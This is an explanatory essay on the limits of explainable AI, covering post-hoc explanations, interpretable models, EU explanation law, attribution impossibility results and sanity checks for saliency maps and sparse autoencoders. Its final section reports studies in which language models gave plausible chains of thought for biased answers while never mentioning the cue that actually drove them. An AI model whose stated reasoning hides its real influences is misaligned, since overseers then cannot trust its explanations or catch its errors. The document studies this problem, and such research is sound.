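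These errors were useful, but in each case the user had a way to catch mistakes. Astronomers could compare a predicted position with the sky, and the writer could reread the document. A doctor looking at a heat map may have no independent way to check what the model relied on. Epicycles were also useful only for prediction. They would have misled anyone who wanted to know why the planets moved that way. Similarly, an explanation based on postcodes might predict a bank's refusals very well even if the model was using race, but it would mislead someone investigating discrimination.

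Sarkar presents an argument but no experiment of his own. Part of the argument also counts against explanation tools, because if people can use a model successfully without any explanation, they may not need a flawed one.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned about chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that became stronger than any human at the game by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans, which they called concepts. They kept those that they could teach to another AI system and that contained information absent from human games. They also tested the search method on known chess themes. When they strengthened the pattern for a theme inside AlphaZero, it got better at puzzles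 on that theme, which is evidence that the pattern affected its choice of moves.

The researchers then turned the new concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each player first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the study reported and the number of puzzles each player saw.

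| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their comments suggest that some of them understood the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop, because the pawn's new position would be a weakness later. One grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the retreat square, but called the provocation "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's line. This player at first found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on that concept, but later found it in two of the four new ones.

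The numbers are very small, though, and the fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. All four players studied AlphaZero's moves before the final test, so there was no control group. Some of the gain could have come from practice, from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, or from easier puzzles in the final round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Their peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), again reports on four grandmasters.

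Even if the players did learn the concepts, the result is little evidence for or against heat maps or lists of factors. The grandmasters learned from worked examples, with no simplified account of how AlphaZero chose its moves, and they already had a lifetime of chess knowledge. The researchers also didn't compare their puzzles with AlphaZero positions chosen in a simpler way, so it isn't clear how much the extracted concepts contributed.

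## The case for testing the system instead of explaining it

An organisation that cannot show that its explanations work could stop relying on them. Rudin argues that it should switch to an inherently interpretable model whenever the stakes are high. Other researchers, mostly in medicine, would accept a model that nobody can follow if it has done well in rigorous tests. Both Rudin and these researchers consider a post-hoc explanation a poor reason to use a system.

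### Why an explanation cannot fully match the model

Rudin says that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be the same model, and a bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation model that agrees with the original for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

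Matching every output would not be enough to make a surrogate an explanation either, because it could compute those outputs differently from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether police will arrest a defendant again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a score that never included it. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

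A judge deciding one defendant's bail needs to know whether the explanation is right in this case, and the defenders' comparison with scientific models is little help with that.

### How accurate interpretable models are

Rudin argues that replacing a black box with a simpler model often doesn't make predictions much worse for structured data, such as a table with columns for age and debt. When such data is well prepared, she writes, random forests and neural networks often predict no better than much simpler models. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin won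 a prize with an interpretable model, and she reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on FICO's data.

She also compares COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs, with three rules that the program CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models had similar rates of true and false positives. The rules are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries at random, they would make at least one error on nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 entries.

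To find such rules, CORELS searches for the list f that minimises

(1/n) Σ 1[case i is misclassified by f] + λ · size(f),

where n is the number of past cases and size(f) is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS finish the Florida data in under a minute.

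The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result therefore shows that a secret score did no better than three public rules, but it does not show that three rules can match a neural network. Similar error rates also don't show that either model is accurate enough for bail decisions. The grid and FICO results bear more directly on her claim, but both come from projects she took part in.

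Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. Any finite dataset allows many models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough for people to follow. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it may not hold for a particular dataset. Finding the simple model may also take a lot of computation and expert time.

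She concedes that, for photographs, deep learning has major advantages and nobody has a clear definition of interpretability. She describes a network that labels a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from its training images. The network computes the label from these comparisons. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from, but a viewer still has to work out how one throat resembles another.

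Rudin's proposed law would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version that requires the organisation using the black box to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That would be very hard to prove, since a search may fail only because it wasn't thorough. Rudin's weaker alternative would make organisations report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. This seems more practical, and it would produce the evidence needed to judge her claim about accuracy.

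None of this helps much with large language models, because nobody has yet built a general-purpose one whose decision rule a person could follow from question to answer. A bank may be able to score loans with a short table of points, but it can't use one to summarise customers' letters. Rudin's ban would still allow a language model for that job, because no equally accurate interpretable model exists.

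### Testing AI as medicine tests drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses this example to argue that measured performance can justify using a medical AI system that nobody can explain. He objects to an older requirement that expert systems justify their advice from causal knowledge of the field and its principles. He argues that medicine often lacks such knowledge and that doctors' decisions rest partly on experience and associations they can't fully explain, so the requirement would hold AI to a standard that good doctors don't meet.

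Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the explanation tools themselves. They think current methods are unlikely to win doctors' trust, make decisions about individual patients transparent or reduce bias in those decisions, as people had hoped. They recommend thorough validation instead, both on new patients from where the developers got their data and on patients from elsewhere.

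Ghassemi and 48 co-authors extend the argument well beyond medicine in a February 2026 position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Users could rely on the certificate much as patients rely on doctors without knowing any pharmacology. The paper gives the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Researchers would continue to study how models work, and developers could still use explanation tools for debugging.

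Afroogh and colleagues add that even a correct account of a model may reveal little about the world. Suppose age does not predict default, and a loan model uses it only to remove age-related variation from inputs that do. A feature attribution could correctly give age a high score, leading a loan officer to conclude that age predicts default. Even though the explanation was accurate, it would give the officer no reason to think the model's decisions were sound.

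They also claim that post-hoc explanation involves a logical paradox. A complete explanation makes the original model unnecessary, as Rudin argued, but an incomplete one needs another model to explain how it relates to the original, and that model needs another, without end. The second half of this argument is unconvincing. Passengers don't need a second map to explain an incomplete subway map, because they can find out whether it gets them to the right station. Researchers can likewise measure how often a surrogate is wrong without building another surrogate.

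The case for certification is stronger for AI agents, which choose what tools to use and in what order. An explanation written afterwards may leave out much of what several agents did. Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that the software enforces while the agents run. Logs record the steps an agent took, though not why it took them.

### What a performance test leaves out

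Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 950 of 1,000 test patients (95%). It may still work badly for one group of them. For example, it could be right about 880 of 900 patients in one group (98%) but only 70 of 100 in another. Testers can find this problem by reporting results for each group, but a doctor still can't tell from those results whether the model's diagnosis for a particular patient is right.

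Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a diagnosis is correct, because a model can rely on sensible features and still get the diagnosis wrong. Explanations can help in a more limited way, by showing that the model relied on something a doctor knows to be wrong or irrelevant. Experiments are needed to test whether doctors notice such errors.

Test results may also stop applying when conditions change. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on the patients, the equipment and the way staff record information. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from portable machines. It could do well where staff used those machines mainly for the sickest patients, and badly where they used them for everyone. Rudin thinks that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem,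 and so would a post-hoc explanation, even though Rudin criticizes such explanations. Tests at hospitals that used portable machines differently could also expose it. Afroogh and colleagues mention a similar failure in a model for predicting sepsis, which had learned to detect hospital routines instead of signs of the disease.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a good drug trial measures what happens to patients, while many tests of AI measure only whether the predictions were correct. An accurate model won't help patients if doctors ignore it or apply it to the wrong cases, and a less accurate model that doctors understand and use well might do more good. Supporters of London's view can accept this and ask for AI trials that measure patients' health.

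*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, answers the critics more directly. It argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a black box, make doctors using AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments with clinicians can test the claim about accuracy, but the claim about justification concerns what a doctor should be able to tell a patient.

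### The right to contest a decision

Afroogh and colleagues write that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. Many people would disagree if the system had just refused them a loan or a university place. On their view, a person may have a right to reasons even if those reasons don't make the system more accurate. Without reasons, the person can't challenge the decision, correct a mistake or do better next time. The argument is especially strong for public agencies, because someone unhappy with one bank can try another but usually has no alternative to the state.

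Performance tests don't meet this demand. An applicant whose file contains a clerical error gains nothing from learning that the lender's model is right 95% of the time.

The argument from rights also makes accurate explanations more important. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a false reason won't help anyone contest a decision or improve their next application. Even a true reason may not be enough. A lender that admits it refused someone because of their postcode has explained the decision but not shown that it was fair. Some legal scholars therefore think people need a justification that states the grounds for a decision and lets them challenge those grounds.

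### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, include information that helps users explain or interpret its output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a listed high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

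The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 13 is one of these duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether people can make much use of it before December 2027.

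The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", under Article 15(1)(h). The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information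 to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

None of these provisions requires evidence that an explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it. The words "actually applied" mean that an invented explanation would break the law, and "intelligible" means that an incomprehensible one would too. But the law doesn't set a minimum score for faithfulness, name a way to measure it or require companies to test explanations on people. Article 13 is more specific about performance, requiring the instructions to report the accuracy the supplier found when testing the system.

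*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) warns that vague rules could turn explanation into a box-ticking exercise. It overstates the problem when it says the AI Act doesn't refer to explainability at all. The paper quotes the 2021 proposal, but the final Act includes a right to an explanation in Article 86. The broader complaint still holds, because Article 86 doesn't define what counts as an adequate explanation.

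### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Vague rules matter more when the organisation giving the explanation would rather not be challenged. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who suspects discrimination. The developer wants the most informative explanation available, while the bank has a reason to choose one that the applicant can't dispute. The bank risks little by doing so because it may never deal with that applicant again.

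The bank could change the stated reasons without lying, because it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and often the reference data with which the method compares the applicant. Different methods often disagree about the same decision, so choosing the method may be enough. In one constructed example, Bordt and colleagues kept the model and the applicant fixed but replaced reference data from the applicant's own group with data from the whole population. This moved almost all the influence from one feature to another.

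Counterfactuals, the form that the Court of Justice suggested, also leave a lot of choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in a public set of German loan data. They also compared two models with similar accuracy, 76% and 74%. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the more accurate model also worked for the other. A bank could therefore influence its explanations by choosing between two models that a regulator would find equally acceptable.

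These experiments show that banks could manipulate explanations, but not how often they do. A regulator could limit this by specifying the method and the reference data in advance. Bordt and colleagues would reply that the bank could still choose its model, and that nobody could prove the regulator's method correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. But some stated reasons are plainly false, such as a postcode that the model never received, and a court can reject those without deciding which remaining explanation is best.

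They recommend testing the system directly. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an independent examiner must be able to submit cases and see the results. An examiner with that access can ignore the explanation and check, for example, whether the model treats men and women differently. Publishing the code and training data would allow more thorough tests, although examining a large system could take more staff and money than most regulators have.

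Such an examination can uncover discrimination across thousands of cases, but it is unlikely to find a clerical error in one applicant's file. To find one, the applicant needs to see their own data and the rule the lender applied to it, which an interpretable model can provide. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this.

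## Does the simplified explanation match the model?

An explanation that attributes an output to a postcode the model never received is easy to reject. It is harder to judge one that names inputs the model uses, because people can disagree about how much each input matters. Standard methods can assign different importance to the same inputs, even for a model small enough to write out in full.

### A model with two inputs

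Suppose a model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To explain this model with a linear surrogate, a program chooses a, b and c so that a + bx₁ + cx₂ is as close as possible to the output, counting all four cases equally. When x₁ is 1, the average output is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. When x₁ is 0, it is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The averages are equal, so the slope b is 0. The same calculation for x₂ gives c = 0, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 in every case.

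Both slopes are correct as averages, because changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output in one case and lowers it in the other. But anyone who concluded from the slope of 0 that x₁ doesn't matter would be wrong, because changing either input alone always flips the output.

Shapley attribution, the method behind SHAP, gives a different answer for the case (1,0), where the output is 1. If the program knows neither input, it averages all four outputs and gets 0.5. If it knows only that x₁ = 1, it averages the outputs for (1,0) and (1,1), which is again 0.5. Knowing only that x₂ = 0 also gives 0.5. Only when it knows both does the prediction rise to 1. So the input revealed first earns nothing and the second earns 0.5. Averaging over the two possible orders,

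φ₁ = ½(0) + ½(0.5) = 0.25 and φ₂ = ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25.

The two scores add up to 0.5, the gap between the starting prediction and the output. They divide the credit for that gap equally, which is reasonable because neither input closes it alone. But they don't predict the effect of a change, since changing either input would lower the output by 1, four times its score.

Other reasonable settings give different answers for the same case. A surrogate can give nearby cases more weight, as LIME does. Here the case itself has a weight of 1, the two cases that differ in one input have ½ each, and the case that differs in both has ¼. A Shapley calculation can compare (1,0) with one reference case instead of an average.

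| Method, applied to the case (1,0) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, all cases count equally | 0 | 0 |
| Linear surrogate, nearby cases count more | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| Shapley, averaging absent inputs over 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, compared with (0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, compared with (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

All five calculations are correct, but they measure different things. None of them shows the model's rule, which fits in one short sentence.

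### Disagreement between methods

People who use these tools often run into such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used the tools regularly. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one tool scored a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another scored it as a reason against.

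The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. They trained a neural network to predict from seven inputs whether a defendant's COMPAS score was high or low. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants. In a test on news stories, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs, the same word appeared in the same position less than 10% of the time.

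For images, how well the methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches of a picture or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. But a loan officer who sees only a list of "most important factors" can't tell what was measured. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Even when LIME and this version of SHAP agree, they may share the same errors, because both fit linear models to altered copies of the input.

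### Deletion tests

A deletion test can help choose between two explanations. For each explanation, a program removes the top-ranked input, runs the model again, removes the next input, and continues down the list. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a wolf. If removing the top tenth of one heat map lowers this to 30%, and removing the top tenth of another lowers it only to 70%, the first map gets the better score. Testers usually plot the output against the share of inputs removed and summarise the curve by the area under it. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the top-ranked parts first, so a faithful ranking should make the output rise quickly.

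The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the removed inputs. In the two-input model, if a program removes an input from the case (1,0) by setting it to 0, removing x₁ lowers the output to 0, while removing x₂ changes nothing because x₂ was already 0. If the program sets removed inputs to 1 instead, only removing x₂ changes the output. Whichever Shapley calculation used the same replacement as the test therefore scores better, so a researcher could decide which one does by choosing the replacement.

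Deletion and insertion tests can also disagree, even when both results are correct, because one input can back up another. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both are 1. Setting one input to 0 has no effect because the other is enough, so the deletion test suggests that the top-ranked input is useless. Starting from (0,0), restoring either input raises the output to 1, so the insertion test suggests that the same input is sufficient.

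With photographs, removal also produces images unlike any the model saw in training. A photograph of a wolf with parts greyed out may get a lower score because the image is strange, not because the missing parts mattered. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this with a test called Remove and Retrain, in which the researcher deletes the top-ranked features from the data and trains the model again. But this produces a different model, which may rely on different features. If two columns of a table contain the same information and one is deleted, the retrained model can use the other without losing accuracy, even if the original depended entirely on the deleted column. Krishna and colleagues add that many people who need an explanation have no access to the underlying model, so they couldn't retrain it.

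### What feature scores cannot settle

The two-input example also shows that different models can have identical scores, so someone who had only the scores could not predict how changing the inputs would affect the output. A second model, 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, outputs 1 for (1,0), and Shapley attribution with the same averaging again gives each input 0.25. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the first model's output to 0 but the second's only to 0.5. Changing both inputs leaves the first model's output at 1 and lowers the second's to 0.

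Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this problem. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method produces scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over some baseline data:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

If a model is a sum of functions that each use one input, a linear method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case being explained.

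Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. They look only at the attribution and choose between the two possibilities. Let specificity be the probability that they correctly answer "raise" and sensitivity the probability that they correctly answer "lower", each taken for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that

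specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof works because the scores depend on the baseline data, which can be far from the applicant. Take a model with income as its only input. By completeness, income's score is the output for this applicant minus the average output. Suppose two models both output 0.6 for the applicant and both average 0.5. Income would score 0.1 in each, even if one model's output rises with income near the applicant's own income and the other's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues could give an input any score they liked by changing a model's outputs far from the applicant, without changing how the model treated similar applicants.

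The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to inputs with a fairly large number of separate values, but it doesn't cover inputs that are only 0 or 1.
- The model is flexible enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the case with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models can't, and for them the scores do reveal the direction of an effect.

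This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that SHAP fails on any particular network. The researchers therefore also studied average performance, and proved that for one very simple family of curves, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of changing one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less worrying because it concerned individual pixels, and few users need to know what one pixel does.

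Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model many times on altered inputs. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can enter higher incomes. This gives a reliable answer about the model, but only for the changes the bank tries.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, makes the related argument that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. Suppose a loan dataset contains two almost identical measures of debt. One training run might produce a model that relies on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them.

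### Inputs that help the model but say nothing about the outcome

A faithful attribution can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Imagine a model that estimates how much flour is in a parcel by subtracting the weight of the empty box, x₂, from the weight of the whole parcel, x₁. If the packers choose boxes at random, the weight of a box is unrelated to the amount of flour, but the model still needs x₂ to remove the part of x₁ that isn't flour.

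Statisticians call an input like the box weight a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies a general version of this setup. The first input is a signal plus noise (x₁ = z + η), the second is the noise alone (x₂ = η), and the target depends only on the signal z. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly and gives x₂ a weight of −1.

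Many popular methods treat x₂ as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods on artificial data where the researchers knew which inputs were related to the target, and many did poorly when suppressors were present. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes the practical risks. An expert may reject a good model because an irrelevant factor has a high score, and a counterfactual may recommend changing something that has no effect on the real outcome. In the flour example, entering a lighter box would raise the model's estimate without adding flour to the parcel.

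These results count against attribution methods only if the methods are meant to find inputs related to the outcome. A large score for the box correctly describes the model. In Afroogh and colleagues' loan example, the high score for age could mislead a loan officer, but an auditor would need it to check whether the model uses age.

### Replacing the model's weights with random ones

Whereas a deletion test changes the input, a randomisation test changes the model by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. The new network has learned nothing, so an explanation that depends on what the original had learned should change a great deal. If a heat map still looks the same, it can't have been showing what the original network had learned.

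*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to several methods for making heat maps. The researchers randomised a network for classifying photographs one layer at a time, starting at the output. Maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a popular method, changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. These maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

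Randomising the network scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for and against the label, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible in the map. Anyone judging by eye might have accepted the map as an explanation of a network that could no longer recognise birds.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit for a network trained this way on handwritten digits. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, points out that methods that failed the randomisation tests had done well on other quality measures.

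*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how much a failure proves, arguing that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of the trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, highlighting the right object for the trained network and producing a visibly different map for the random one.

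Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. A program that used the network's weights to scatter coloured dots over a photograph would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did, even though the dots would explain nothing about the network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once, and as a result the usual statistical analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with explanation tools that find plausible structure in random networks. It recommends that researchers also run each tool on a randomised copy of the network and report how far the real result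 exceeds the random one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of a sample of features from each SAE, based on text that activated the feature. The researchers scored each label by whether a language model could use it to pick out other words that activated the same feature.

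For the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. This doesn't show that the features were equally good, because a random network still receives the same numbers each time a particular word appears. A feature can therefore respond to that word alone, and a label like "the word *file*" can easily score well. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

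They also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few words in every layer. The SAEs had therefore captured a real difference between trained and random networks that the standard score did not reflect.

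SAE researchers made a similar point when the first version of the paper appeared. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one person blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be "qualitatively much worse". Another pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar check on a very small model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-word features in the random version and could make little sense of the others. Both commenters defended SAEs fairly well, but they also conceded that a high labelling score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

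Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check how many an SAE would find. In the more realistic version of this test, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well while dividing it into the wrong parts.

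The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. An SAE represents each feature as a direction in the space of the model's activity, and training normally adjusts these directions freely. In the main comparison, they forced every direction to stay close to a random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for labelling, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a known concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

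But the restriction was looser than it sounds. A direction could turn until its cosine similarity to its starting direction fell to 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Gemma's activity at that layer consists of 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting one, so it could still learn a lot in training. SAEs whose directions could not move at all did clearly worse. They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts and accounted for 58% of the variation in the activity, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

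The tests do have serious problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures of SAE quality from a widely used collection. At some settings, scores on two of them got worse as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better. Others were too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs. In the test that looks for a concept with a single feature, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The ordinary and restricted SAEs differed by only 0.03, so their near-tie may partly reflect an insensitive test.

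### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Even an explanation that reflects what a network has learned may hold only for the kind of data the researchers used to check it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on tasks such as matching brackets and completing computer code. They simplified each network's internal activity, for example by keeping only the directions along which it varied most or by grouping similar states. Then they compared the simplified version with the original, both on data like the training data and on new data that required the network to apply its rules more widely.

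The simplified versions consistently matched the original networks better on the familiar data than on the new data. On the new data, some failed where the original network succeeded, and others succeeded where it failed. In the second case, a researcher studying the simplified version would wrongly conclude that the network reliably followed a rule.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of how this can happen. A network had learned to identify an easy feature and a hard feature of its inputs. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which its activity varied most, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions. Someone who plotted the activity in two dimensions, as researchers often do, might conclude that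 the network had never learned the hard feature.

A surrogate that matched a loan model on last year's applicants could fail in the same way on next year's if the economy changed.

### Whether a chain of thought names the real influence

A language model's chain of thought has no scores to compare, but researchers can add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this method. In one test, the answer options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples were reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers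 and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Lanham and colleagues tested chains of thought from Claude models more directly that year, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. They cut the text short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after most of its reasoning is removed, it probably didn't need that text to reach the answer, even if the removed steps were a correct argument for it.

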